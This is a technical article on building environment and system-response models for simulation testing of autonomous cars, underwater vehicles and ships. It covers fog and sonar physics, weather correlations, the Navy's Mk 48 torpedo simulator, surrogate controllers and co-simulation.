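Underwater vehicles rely mainly on sound, which is harder to model than light in fog because it bends. As sound passes between layers of water, cos θ/*c* stays constant, where θ is the sound's angle from the horizontal and *c* is its speed in that layer. Sound that starts at 2 degrees below the horizontal, where *c* is 1,500 m/s, levels out and turns back up where *c* reaches 1,500/cos 2°, or 1,500.9 m/s. A temperature change of one degree Celsius changes the speed of sound by about 3 or 4 m/s, so a difference of a quarter of a degree can determine whether this sound reaches deeper water, and a sonar may miss an object that it detected the day before.

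Modellers summarise the result as transmission loss, the number of decibels sound loses between two points. In the simplest case, where sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss over *d* metres is 20 log₁₀ *d* decibels plus a small amount for absorption. In a real sea, the loss also depends on the water's depth, the material of the seabed and the speed of sound at every depth.

In *Enhancing Realism in Computer Simulations*, Newman, Biondo and colleagues (2002) proposed calculating underwater sound loss in advance, because detailed calculations were too slow for a simulation with many moving vehicles. They divided an area of sea into regions with similar depth, seabed and sound-speed profile. They then picked pairs of locations and ran an acoustic model for many combinations of frequency and depth. One application required 10,400 runs for a single pair. Each run produced a curve of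 loss against distance. A clustering algorithm grouped similar curves and kept one from each group, and the simulation took its values from the nearest match.

They measured how far two curves *r* and *s* differ by

d = √( Σ (c_r,i − c_s,i)² / m )

where c_r,i is the loss on curve *r* at the *i*-th of *m* distances. This is an average, so it can hide a large difference at one distance. If two curves agree at 99 distances and differ by 20 decibels at the hundredth, *d* is only 2 decibels. For a war game, which was one of the uses that Newman and colleagues had in mind, that hardly matters. A tester looking for a performance boundary might need exactly the detail that the clustering removed.

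### Weather and sea records

The fog formula shows how a visibility of 50 metres affects a sensor, but not how often visibility falls that low. Modellers get that frequency from weather records. Since β is about 3/V, they can convert a weather station's visibility readings into values of β and work out how often fog of each simulated density occurs. Visibility readings can't be matched in this way to a fog control that runs from 0 to 100 with no physical unit.

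The simplest statistical model replays the weather record hour by hour. This preserves how conditions occur together, but never produces weather worse than the station recorded. A modeller can instead fit a probability distribution to each factor and draw new weather from these distributions, but must then restore the connections between factors.

Leaving out correlations between conditions can be a serious mistake. Suppose there is fog in 5% of hours and the road is slick in 10%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.5% of hours. But if the road is slick in 40% of foggy hours, they coincide in 2%. The car in the earlier example failed only when it met both, so sampling the two independently would give a failure rate a quarter of the true value.

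One remedy is to draw the fog first and then draw the friction from a distribution for foggy hours. Another is a copula, a function *C* that joins two separate distributions F and G into a joint one:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

The choice of the copula *C* matters most for the worst conditions. The popular Gaussian copula treats the most extreme values of two factors as almost independent, even if their ordinary values are strongly correlated. A storm that brings both record waves and record currents would then be far too rare in the simulation.

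Rare extremes are difficult even for a single factor. Twenty years of sea records have only an 18% chance of containing a wave so high that it comes once in a hundred years. Statisticians therefore fit a curve to the highest values and extend it. Among storms whose waves exceed some threshold, the usual formula for the share that exceed it by more than *y* is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail dies out. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

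At a site with ten storms a year above 4 metres and a scale parameter σ of 1 metre, the hundred-year wave is the height that one storm in a thousand exceeds. This height is about 9 metres if the shape parameter ξ is −0.1, 11 metres if ξ is 0 and 14 metres if ξ is 0.1. Twenty years of data provide 200 storms, which leave a standard error of about 0.07 in ξ, too large to distinguish these cases reliably. An environment model should therefore give the whole range, along with the years and location of the measurements.

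### Maps and recorded traffic

Maps and terrain data provide the fixed part of the scene, including factors such as gradient that have a direct physical effect. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a 10% downhill slope lengthens the braking distance by half, because gravity cancels a third of the braking force.

*The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) describes how mapping companies collected detailed three-dimensional road maps with sensor-equipped vehicles and, in some cases, freelance drivers. A driverless car compares its lidar scan with such a map to work out its position to within centimetres. If the simulated road is built from the same map that the car uses, the car's map is always right. To find out what happens when roadworks have moved a lane, a tester has to move the lane in the simulated road and leave the car's map unchanged.

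Fadaie also reported that Waymo's simulator did not cover perception at the time. It could test how a car planned its way through traffic, but not whether fog prevented the car from detecting that traffic. The description is seven years old, but any environment model that leaves out a sensor is likewise unable to test how the surroundings affect what that sensor detects.

Models of other road users start from recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) cites highD, a set of vehicle movements that researchers filmed from drones above German motorways. The quickest way to use such data is to replay it, but the replayed vehicles don't react to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the recorded car it replaces, the vehicle behind drives into it.

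To get vehicles that react, modellers fit a formula for driver behaviour. In the widely used intelligent driver model, a driver at speed *v*, with a gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, accelerates at

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s₀ is the gap when stationary, T is the time gap the driver likes to keep, Δv is the closing speed, *a* is the maximum acceleration and *b* is a comfortable rate of braking. Fitting means choosing values that reproduce the recorded movements. In steady traffic at 20 m/s, with v₀ at 30 m/s and s₀ at 2 metres, a driver with T = 1.5 seconds keeps a gap of 36 metres, and one with T = 1 second keeps a gap of 25 metres. That difference may determine whether the car behind can stop in time in a simulated emergency.

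Values fitted to German motorways in good weather may not hold in a wet city, or for people who behave differently around a car with nobody in it. A modeller can widen the range of T to allow for this, but the motorway recordings don't show how much wider it should be.

### Scenario libraries

Crash reports show which situations have already caused harm. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa's typology of pre-crash scenarios, published by the US Department of Transportation in 2007, sorts crashes by what happened just before them. Ji and colleagues also started from accident reports when they tested Autoware. ISO recommends labelling the scenarios in a library with attributes from ISO's taxonomy, so that testers can find those within a particular car's operational design domain (ODD).

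A library of crashes contains too many situations that human drivers handle badly and too few that only a computer handles badly. People hardly ever stop for a stop sign pictured in an advertisement, for example, so crash reports would rarely mention one. The library is also a poor guide to how often a situation occurs, because it leaves out the times when the situation ended well. Adding records of failures by autonomous vehicles reduces the first problem, but solving the second requires records of ordinary driving.

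### The US Navy's modelled ocean

For more than two decades, the US Navy has used simulators at Newport, Rhode Island, to test the Mk 48 torpedo. A torpedo steers itself by sonar, so its performance depends on how sound travels in the water. In the Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility, real torpedo hardware receives its inputs from a modelled ocean, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing.

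In 2002, the Navy tested whether new torpedo software had fixed a problem found in shallow water two years earlier. *Mark 48 Mods*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, states that the Navy ran this test at a different site, which raised doubts about whether the acoustic conditions were comparable. An earlier simulator, the Weapons Analysis Facility, could have tested both software versions in the same simulated water. But when the Navy's test command accredited it in July 2007, the approval covered only side-by-side comparisons in deep water, according to DOT&E, and the Navy did its shallow-water testing at sea.

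According to DOT&E, simulation runs in the newer facility began in June 2019. *MK 48 Torpedo Modifications*, DOT&E's entry for the 2020 fiscal year, describes the plan for checking them. Between November 2019 and September 2020, the Navy collected data from 115 exercise firings, 102 during fleet training and 13 in a dedicated test off Hawaii, and began to compare the torpedo's behaviour in the water with that in the simulator. DOT&E expected that the facility, once accredited for both submarine and surface-ship targets, would cut at-sea runs for the next version, APB 6, by about half.

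The comparison soon ran short of data from some conditions. DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* for 2021 reports 193 firings at sea over the whole test programme, 66 more than planned. But the Navy made fewer firings than planned under certain conditions, partly because submarines were not available where those conditions occurred. DOT&E warned that the lack of data from one ocean environment could affect the validation of the simulator. Extra firings in familiar water could not replace the missing data. DOT&E's 2022 entry lists acoustically challenging environments among the conditions with too little data, so the gap was in water where a model of sound is most likely to be wrong.

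The facility was still useful. In the 2021 fiscal year, it ran 216 simulated engagements, while the Navy fired six times at sea. According to DOT&E's entry for 2023, it also provided evidence that an interim software version, APB 5+, performed no worse against submarines than the previous version. Comparing two versions requires a less accurate ocean model than making an absolute prediction, because an error in the modelled water affects both versions. The error cancels out unless the new software responds differently to it.

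No later report shows that the Navy has halved the live tests. In 2023, it still intended to do so for APB 6 on the existing hardware (Mod 7), but some of the facility's models of surface ships and reverberation were unfinished. A year later, DOT&E described the reduction as applying to APB 6 on the next hardware version, Mod 8, and wrote that the Navy first had to collect data from the missing environments. The Navy now expects to finish testing Mod 8 in fiscal year 2029, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

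The public may not find out whether the saving is achieved. In July 2025, DOT&E stopped overseeing the torpedo's operational testing because the programme no longer counted as a major acquisition. It therefore did not evaluate the Navy's 30 firings that May, 12 of them with APB 6. Its recommendations from the year before, including collecting the missing data and finishing the models, were still outstanding.

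### Scenes from learned models

Neural networks can also learn an environment model from data. Newman and colleagues described an early attempt at the University of Washington, in which a network learned to approximate a slow acoustic model from 24 inputs, such as sensor depth and type of seabed. The network was fast, but it worked only for water that hardly changed across a region.

More recent networks produce whole street scenes. Some reconstruct a real place from a car's camera and lidar recordings, adjusting a three-dimensional scene until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. A tester can then move the virtual car into another lane or add a pedestrian. Other networks, often called world models, train on large amounts of footage and then generate new video from a description, a starting image or a planned route. Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos, both from 2025, are world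 models.

Reconstructing a street from camera recordings saves the work of building it by hand and keeps details that a designer would leave out, such as odd signs or worn lane markings. It is less reliable for anything the cameras did not record. If the recording car passed a parked van only on the van's left, the network's version of its right side is a guess, and the simulation relies more on such guesses as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route.

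A generative model can add a snowstorm to a street where nobody has recorded one, but it is trained to produce images that look realistic, which may not be physically correct. Fog is simple to check. In uniform fog with an extinction coefficient β of 0.03 per metre, an object should keep 47% of its contrast at 25 metres, 22% at 50 and 5% at 100. If a generated scene shows near and far objects as equally faint, no uniform fog could produce it, and a failure in that scene may never happen on a road.

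Video also contains no friction coefficient, so a generated road may look icy while the simulated car grips it as if it were dry, unless somebody sets the friction separately. In the three equations, the network supplies what the sensors receive (*h*), but the tester still needs a physical model of how the car moves (*f*).

### Conditions nobody has listed

All of these models are limited to what their makers knew or happened to record. ISO acknowledges that this applies to its own taxonomy, saying that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where the system operates.

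Deliberately varying the conditions in a simulation can reveal effects that its makers did not foresee, if the model has enough physical detail. Langford's search could find the most damaging raindrops only because his simulator placed each drop individually. But variation cannot add a part that the model lacks, such as the queue for Waymo's remote agents during the San Francisco power cut.

Field records can supply details missing from a simulation, but usually only after something has gone wrong, and they may not show the cause. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* notes that real driving datasets typically lack measurements of visibility. An engineer might find a missed pedestrian on a foggy morning in such data, but not the value of β needed to recreate the fog.

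A fleet's records can be used to estimate how often it will meet types of scenario it has not yet logged. If the fleet has logged N scenarios and n₁ types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next scenario is of a new type is roughly n₁/N (the Good–Turing estimate). With a million scenarios and 200 types that appeared once, about one scenario in 5,000 would be of a new type. The estimate holds only while the fleet keeps operating in the same conditions, and types that the logging system cannot tell apart are counted as one.

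The wording of the ODD determines how unknown conditions are treated. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which allow everything not explicitly excluded, from restrictive ones, which allow only what they list. Under a permissive definition, a condition that nobody thought of counts as one the car can handle. Under a restrictive definition, it falls outside the ODD, where ISO expects the car to carry out a fallback manoeuvre. The car must first detect that it has left its ODD, and its designers may not have given it a way to detect a condition they did not know about.

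## Modelling the system's response and running it inside the environment model

The system response model describes what the system does in a given environment (*R* in the earlier notation). If the environment model simulates a car in fog on a slick road, for example, the response model is needed to find out whether the car stops. The response model can be the real software, the real hardware or a fast imitation, and it runs in a loop with the environment model.

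### One step of the loop

The car from the fog-and-friction example travels at 20 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and detects a stationary obstacle at 60 metres in fog. The friction coefficient is 0.3. The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and at the start of one step the obstacle is 61 metres ahead.

The simulator holds the state of the environment, i.e. the fog, the friction and the position and speed of every object. From this, a sensor model works out what the car's sensors return. The obstacle is still out of range, so they return an empty road, and the controller decides to hold its speed. A motion model moves the car forward by 2 metres. The simulator then updates the environment, in which the obstacle is now 59 metres away, and the next step begins. The table shows this step and two later ones:

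| | Start | After 0.1 s | After 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | 61 m | 59 m | 49 m |
| Sensor reading | empty road | obstacle at 59 m | obstacle at 49 m |
| Decision | hold speed | hold speed (still reacting) | brake fully |
| Speed at the end of the step | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 19.7 m/s |
| Distance at the end of the step | 59 m | 57 m | 47 m |

The car hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s. The stopping-distance formula gives 10.3 m/s, and the simulated crash is slightly faster because the car detected the obstacle a metre late. With steps of half a second, the car would move 10 metres between sensor readings. It might then not detect the obstacle until it was 50 metres away, and hit it at almost 13 m/s. Steps that are too long can therefore make a car look more sensitive to fog than it is.

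### Parameters and elements

Elimelech and colleagues divide the contents of an environment into parameters and elements. A parameter is essential and acts on the system everywhere, whatever the system's state. In their example of a car on an obstacle course, the parameters are the track's curve, length and width. An element is optional, and the system encounters it only locally. The obstacles are elements, each described by a position and a radius.

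Under this definition, the friction of a road that is equally slippery throughout is a parameter, while a parked van or a single patch of ice is an element. Some conditions can be either, depending on how the modeller represents them. Fog, for example, is a parameter if it covers the whole map uniformly, but an element if it is confined to one dip in the road.

The distinction between elements and parameters affects how much work each new test takes. Suppose a simulated drive lasts 60 seconds, and the tester adds an obstacle that comes within range of the car's lidar after 45 seconds. Nothing changes before then, so the simulator can restart from a state saved at 45 seconds and skip three quarters of the drive. Changing the density of uniform fog alters the first sensor reading, so the whole drive has to run again. Elimelech and colleagues use partial reruns to reduce the computation needed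 to search for failures, and their search adds and removes elements but does not change parameters.

Many weather conditions are parameters, so the shortcut does not help in studying them. It can also give wrong results for elements that other road users react to. If the new obstacle is a van that holds up oncoming traffic from the thirtieth second, the car may meet different traffic well before it can sense the van.

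### Real software in a simulated world

Response models differ in which parts of the loop they keep from the real system:

| Form | Sensing | Decision | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in simulation | simulated sensor signals | real software on an ordinary computer | modelled |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | simulated sensor signals | real software on the system's own computer | modelled, though real fins or wheels may also move |
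| Sensor-error model | true objects with errors added | real decision software | modelled |
| Surrogate that imitates the controller | simulated sensor signals | a neural network trained on the real software's decisions | modelled |

Running the real software has the advantage of including its faults in the test. A model of Autoware, for example, would not have included the startup-order bug, because nobody knew about it until Ji and colleagues ran the software.

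The main drawback is the time each run takes. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one scenario took from tens of seconds to several minutes in two detailed simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech. At a minute each, 10,000 scenarios would take one computer about a week.

A simpler simulator saves some of this time. Sorokin and colleagues ran two open-source driving systems, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX, each in a detailed simulator and a simple one. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator generated lidar data and calculated the forces on the car. The simple one gave the software the true positions of all obstacles and moved the car according to a "bicycle model", which treats each axle's two wheels as one. The simple simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

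However, the two kinds of simulator sometimes disagreed about whether a scenario was safe. A failure that appears only in the simple simulator wastes some of the tester's effort, but it is worse to miss one that the detailed simulator would have found. Sorokin and colleagues therefore ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the verdicts would agree. They used the simple simulator only where the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence. On average, this found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, and all of them were confirmed in the detailed simulator.

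These experiments varied speeds, distances and traffic but not the weather, so the result may not hold in fog or on ice. Simulated fog has no effect on software that receives the true positions of obstacles, and a bicycle model without tyre forces corners the same way on ice as on a dry road.

Detailed simulators can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Army project that used Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, to test driverless trucks. The engine does not model airborne particles well, so a simulated lidar typically performs better in bad weather than a real one. The team switched to a separate lidar model, which calculates how much energy each laser beam loses to rain, fog, snow or dust. The model's developers check each simulated lidar against the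 manufacturer's specifications, then against laboratory measurements, and then in the field, first in clear weather and later in bad. They may have to readjust the simulated lidar when the manufacturer updates the real one's firmware.

### Real hardware in the loop

Software that works on a desktop computer may still fail on the vehicle, because the onboard computer is too slow or a fin turns the wrong way. Hardware-in-the-loop tests, like those in the US Navy's torpedo facility, can reveal such faults before the vehicle leaves the laboratory.

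In *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean*, Meyers and Mangelson (2025) tested the CougUV, a small torpedo-shaped vehicle built by their laboratory at Brigham Young University. While the CougUV sat in the laboratory, HoloOcean, an open-source underwater simulator, sent simulated sensor readings to the vehicle's onboard computer in the same format and at the same rate as the real sensors. The computer calculated the fin angles and sent them to both the real fins and HoloOcean, which worked out how the vehicle would have moved.

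HoloOcean calculates the motion from a standard equation for underwater vehicles:

M dν/dt + C(ν)ν + D(ν)ν + G = τ

Here ν is the vehicle's velocity relative to the water, M is its mass plus an allowance for the water it has to push aside, C covers the effects of rotation, D is drag, G is the effect of weight and buoyancy, and τ is the push from the thruster and fins. A single fin contributes the force

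½ρv²AC_L δ

where ρ is the density of the water, v is the speed of the water past the fin, A is the fin's area, C_L is its lift coefficient and δ is the angle to which it turns. At half the speed, a fin therefore provides only a quarter of the force.

Meyers and Mangelson used more than 50 simulated runs to tune the vehicle's depth controller. They then took the vehicle to a pool and a reservoir, and in July 2025 to Bear Lake in Utah. With the settings from the simulation, it followed commands to change depth and kept a constant height above a gently sloping bed, much as it had in HoloOcean. The results are plotted curves with no average error reported, but they suggest that the motion model was good enough for tuning.

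The match was worse for steering at the surface. In the lake, small waves sometimes left the top fin partly out of the water, which reduced A in the formula. HoloOcean did not model the surface, so A stayed constant in the simulator. The match improved once the vehicle was fully submerged.

These tests provide little evidence about sensitivity to the surroundings. HoloOcean can include a current, but Meyers and Mangelson simulated neither currents nor waves, and the real water was fairly calm. The simulated and real vehicles therefore agreed in conditions that hardly disturbed either. The only disturbance they report, small waves, produced a clear difference between the two.

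Hardware-in-the-loop testing also leaves out the sensors and the programs that read them, so the onboard computer had slightly less to do in the laboratory. Its processor load averaged 26.5% there and 27.4% on the same mission in the reservoir. Meyers and Mangelson conclude that such tests can identify software that is certainly too demanding for the computer. Software that runs close to the computer's limit in the laboratory might still overload it in the water.

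The US Army has done something similar with a full-size heavy military lorry, the Palletized Load System, on a treadmill called the Roadway Simulator at the Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. In December 2021, a person drove a virtual lead vehicle around a digital copy of one of the centre's test tracks, and the real lorry followed it on the treadmill. When the testers put a virtual deer in its path, the lorry stopped. They had turned off its sensors and supplied simulated data instead, so the test covered the decision to brake and the lorry's response, but not whether a real lidar would have detected a deer.

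Bergin and colleagues also describe a program that degrades the lidar data directly. It intercepts the data on their way to the controller and disrupts a chosen percentage of the points in a partly random pattern. Testers can use it to find out quickly how much damage the controller can tolerate, but relating that damage to the weather is harder. Fog weakens distant returns far more than near ones, so losing 20% of points at random is not equivalent to any particular density of fog.

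Tests with real hardware cannot run faster than real time, because a lorry takes as long to brake on a treadmill as on a road. The simulator must also run in real time. If the controller needs a lidar scan every 100 milliseconds and the simulator takes 150 to produce one, the test runs too slowly. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles (2020)* notes that physics-based sensor simulation is so demanding that it deters real-time tests of this kind. Testers may therefore have to combine their most realistic version of the system with a cruder model of its surroundings.

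Virtual testing can still take far less time and money than testing on a track. Bergin and colleagues cite a study of an earlier system, according to which a typical scenario could have revealed in 2.5 hours what took eight to ten weeks of live testing, at a fiftieth of the cost. The comparison is hypothetical, and Bergin and colleagues, who helped to build the tools, don't explain how the study arrived at it. It also doesn't seem to include the project's cost of roughly $16 million. Bergin and colleagues still expect live tests to be necessary, but expect fewer of them.

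### Models of sensor errors

A tester mainly interested in a car's decisions can do without simulated images and laser pulses. The simulator already has a complete list of the objects around the car. A perception error model takes this list and adds the kinds of mistakes the car's sensors and recognition software would make, such as omitting a pedestrian, misplacing a van by half a metre or labelling a lorry as a car. The real decision software then receives the altered list.

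Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

PEM(W) = W + E

where W is the true list of objects and E is the error. If DP is the software that decides how to drive, the car's response is DP(W + E). *CoPEM* (2022) breaks the error down further. For each condition *c* that affects perception, the model has a rule *d_c* for whether the car detects an object at all, and a distribution *p_c* for the errors in its measured position and other properties. The fog-and-friction example used about the simplest possible version, with a fixed detection range for each condition and no errors of position.

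This approach is attractive because realistic sensor data take a lot of computation. A simulated camera has to produce images at the real camera's full resolution and frame rate, and a large neural network then has to process each one. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), trained error models replaced lidar detectors in CARLA. This reduced the computation needed, while measures of how the car planned its route stayed accurate.

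Piazzoni and colleagues cite an argument by Innes and colleagues that a simulation need not look realistic, provided that the errors reaching the decision software have the same distribution as the real ones. This is correct, but the condition is demanding because the timing of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a detector takes ten readings a second and misses a pedestrian in 20% of them. If the misses are independent, any ten consecutive readings have about a one in ten million chance of all being misses. But if the misses come in two-second runs, a car at 20 m/s regularly travels 40 metres without detecting the pedestrian. An error model fitted only to the miss rate would make the two detectors look equally safe.

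The harm an error causes also depends on its position, since missing a parked car directly ahead may cause a crash but missing one behind the vehicle is usually harmless. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore argue that a standard accuracy score cannot measure how safe a perception system is, and that its errors have to be run through the decision software. They fitted error models to nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and used them to compare a camera, a lidar and a combination of both in three simulated urban scenarios.

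An error model's accuracy in each condition depends on its data for that condition. If the recordings all come from clear weather, the model will make clear-weather errors even in the densest simulated fog. Recordings rarely include visibility, so a modeller may be able to fit one set of errors for "fog" but not work out how they grow as the fog thickens. The model also cannot produce kinds of mistake that are absent from its recordings. It would not have predicted that Vassilev and colleagues' detectors would recognise an altered stop sign, lose it and then recognise it again.

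### Surrogates that imitate the system

Surrogate models go further and replace the system's decisions. Some predict only the outcome of a test. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), for example, describes a neural network that estimates how close a drone with the PX4 obstacle-avoidance system will come to an obstacle. Testers can use these estimates to choose a few promising scenarios for full simulation. Sorokin and colleagues argue that such a surrogate is difficult to make for a whole driving system, because the outcome depends on how perception, planning, control and surroundings interact.

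Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, replaced only the controller with a surrogate, a neural network that imitated the decisions of an underwater vehicle's software. The simulator still calculated the sonar readings and the motion. The vehicle had to reach a waypoint and then a recovery point, avoid obstacles, and turn back early if its battery was too low for both. Each mission had one of four outcomes, depending on which of the two points the vehicle reached. Mullins varied seven numbers, which set the obstacles' positions and the initial battery charge.

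The network received the battery level, the directions and distances to the two points and a full circle of sonar readings, and returned a speed and a heading. If the network is trained to reproduce recorded decisions of the real software (supervised learning), a small mistake puts the vehicle in a position that the software never got into, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there.

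A method called DAgger solves this by letting the network steer. At each moment, the real software gives the command it would have chosen, and these corrections become new training examples. Mullins developed a variant, Q-DAgger, which keeps only the examples the network predicted worst. These tend to come from moments when the vehicle avoids an obstacle or turns for home, since most of a mission is spent travelling in a straight line.

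| | Supervised learning | DAgger | Q-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 6 h 12 min | 7 h 41 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Missions with the correct outcome | 6% | 85% | 84% |
| Average path error | 525 m | 70 m | 61 m |

All the networks predicted individual commands with at least 97.5% accuracy, including the one that got the outcome right in only 6% of missions. Random guessing among the four possible outcomes would have done better. Mullins explains that most commands are easy to predict because they only keep the vehicle on a straight path, while the few difficult ones determine the mission's outcome. Small errors also accumulate. If a mission consisted of 100 commands, and each had an independent 97.5% chance of being predicted correctly, only 8% of missions would be free of errors. High accuracy on individual commands is therefore almost no evidence that a surrogate will give the right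 result for a test.

Mullins then compared the performance boundaries of the Q-DAgger surrogate with those of the real software across 5,000 scenarios. He found that 86.8% of the surrogate's boundary regions were also boundary regions of the real software. The surrogate predicted outcomes with 84% accuracy, and about 95% of its errors were in scenarios close to a boundary.

The surrogate thus shows roughly where a boundary lies but is unreliable right beside it. To work around this, Mullins proposes training the surrogate on 50 to 100 runs of the real software, using it for the 6,000 or so runs needed to find the boundaries, and then checking the predicted boundaries with about 100 more runs of the real software. His own surrogate used 250 training runs. The final check exposes boundaries that exist only in the surrogate, but it misses real boundaries that the surrogate lacks because it tests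 only the predicted ones.

The network took 0.004 seconds to make 100 decisions, while the vehicle's original software took 0.49 seconds, about 115 times as long. Some of this difference may come from the programming language and the hardware, because the original was written in MATLAB, which is often slow, and the network ran on a machine with a graphics processor. The simulator also still has to calculate everything else, so if the controller had accounted for half of the computing time, even an infinitely fast replacement would only double the speed of testing.

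The surrogate collided with obstacles slightly more often than the real software did, and it was worst at predicting when the vehicle would abandon the waypoint and return early. Mullins also did not vary the current or the quality of the sonar for this comparison, so the figures don't show whether the surrogate would remain accurate if, for example, noisy water produced sonar readings unlike those in its training examples. A tester who wanted to study such conditions would have to include them in the training runs.

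### Joining models from different tools

The people who model the sea, the engine and the control software often work in different companies and use different tools. Co-simulation lets each model run in its own program and exchange data with the others at fixed moments, called communication points. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used co-simulation to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. They packaged each model as a "functional mock-up unit", a file in a standard format that contains the model's code and a description of its inputs and outputs. A supplier can provide the code in compiled form, so others can run it without seeing how it works.

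At each communication point *t*, the models exchange data according to

u(t) = L y(t)

where y is the list of all the models' outputs, u is the list of all their inputs and L is a matrix that records the connections. In the simplest case, L has a 1 wherever an output feeds an input and a 0 everywhere else. A program called the orchestrator passes the data along these connections, has every model calculate its way to the next communication point, and repeats the process.

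The ship's mission manager selects the next stretch of the route, and an autopilot calculates the rudder command needed to follow it. Two other controllers set the throttle. The collision-avoidance unit receives all of these commands and normally passes them on unchanged. If another ship comes too close, the unit orders half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. The rudder and engine models convert the commands into forces, while separate models supply the speed and direction of the current and the wind. The hull model uses all of this to calculate the ship's new position and speed, which go back to the mission manager and the controllers.

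Because the units are separate, a tester can replace one without changing the rest. Sitorus and colleagues did this with the collision-avoidance system, testing one version and then another in the same simulated traffic. In principle, a tester could also replace the models of wind and current to simulate the same ship in another stretch of sea.

They also modelled the ships in different levels of detail. The two other ships in each test had only a simple speed controller, with no engine model or collision avoidance, because their role was to create difficult situations. This saves computing time, but some of the collisions found might not happen at sea, where the other crew would probably turn away too.

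The architecture has no model of a radar or a lookout, so the collision-avoidance system works directly from the positions and speeds of the other ships. Wind and current can push the ship off course, but fog and heavy rain cannot hide another vessel. To study the effects of fog and rain, a tester would have to insert a sensor model, or a perception error model, between the other ships and the collision-avoidance unit.

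Co-simulation adds error because each model works with old inputs between communication points. If two ships approach each other at 10 m/s and the models exchange data every second, the position each ship has for the other can be wrong by up to 10 metres. If they exchange data every ten seconds, it can be wrong by up to 100 metres. More frequent exchanges reduce the error but slow down the simulation.

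Hidden code makes failures harder to explain, because two moments in a simulation may look identical from outside but lead to different results if some internal quantity differs. It may also rule out partial reruns like those of Elimelech and colleagues, which require the simulator to save and restore the complete state of every model.

### From responses to failure rates

Once a tester knows how a system responds to each environment, they can use the environment model's probabilities to calculate its failure rate. The car in the fog-and-friction example failed in only one of the four combinations, fog on a slick road. If every drive includes one stationary obstacle, the car's failure rate is the share of drives with both fog and a slick road.

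Site A has the same totals as the earlier example of weather records, with fog on 5% of drives and slick roads on 10%, so 0.5% of drives have both if the two are independent. At site B, each occurs on 30% of drives, so 9% have both, again assuming independence. The same car fails 18 times as often at site B, although fog is only six times as common there and slick roads only three times. The tester can work this out without new simulations because the four responses are the same at both sites, provided the fog and the roads at site B are no worse than those in the original tests.

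Now suppose that fog and slick roads at site A tend to occur together, for example on cold, damp mornings, and that there is fog on 40% of drives with slick roads. The share of drives with both is then 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%, eight times as high as before. The totals for fog and for slick roads have not changed:

| Share of drives | Site A, independent | Site A, linked | Site B, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
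| Fog and slick road (the car fails) | 0.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Fog only | 4.5% | 1% | 21% |
| Slick road only | 9.5% | 6% | 21% |
| Neither | 85.5% | 89% | 49% |
| All fog | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| All slick roads | 10% | 10% | 30% |

An environment model that treats fog and friction as independent would pass a check against site A's weather records that looked at one factor at a time. It would produce the right amounts of fog and slick road but still underestimate the failure rate by a factor of eight. Site B would appear 18 times as dangerous as site A, when the real ratio was 2.25.

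The error also makes a tester more likely to miss the failures. In 100 drives sampled from the independent model of site A, there is a 61% chance that the car never fails. If the model includes the link, that chance is less than 2%.

The direction of a conditional probability matters here. In the earlier example, roads were slick in 40% of foggy hours, which gave a result of only 2%. A modeller who misread this as fog in 40% of slick hours would be wrong by a factor of two.

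The chance of meeting an obstacle can also depend on the weather. If one drive in a thousand includes an obstacle, whatever the conditions, all the failure rates fall by a factor of a thousand and the comparison between the sites stays the same. But a stationary obstacle is sometimes a car that has already crashed, and crashes are more likely in fog on a slick road. If one in 200 drives in those conditions included an obstacle, the failure rate at site A would be 200 per million drives instead of 40.

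*Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) combines a model of linked conditions with a model of how an AI component responds to them. The environment model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which records which conditions depend on which others and how conditions at one moment affect those at the next. For fog and slick roads at site A, it would need only three numbers: the share of drives on slick roads, the share of those drives with fog (40%), and the share of other drives with fog (1.1%). A "sensitivity model" then gives the uncertainty of the AI component's predictions under factors such as brightness and contrast. Engineers can use the two models together to compare safeguards before building them.

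In two published case studies of systems that adapt to their surroundings, Scheerer's method gave the same results as simulators built for those systems. In a case study of automated driving, he checked that the predictions behaved plausibly. Neither check compares the predictions with failures in real operation.

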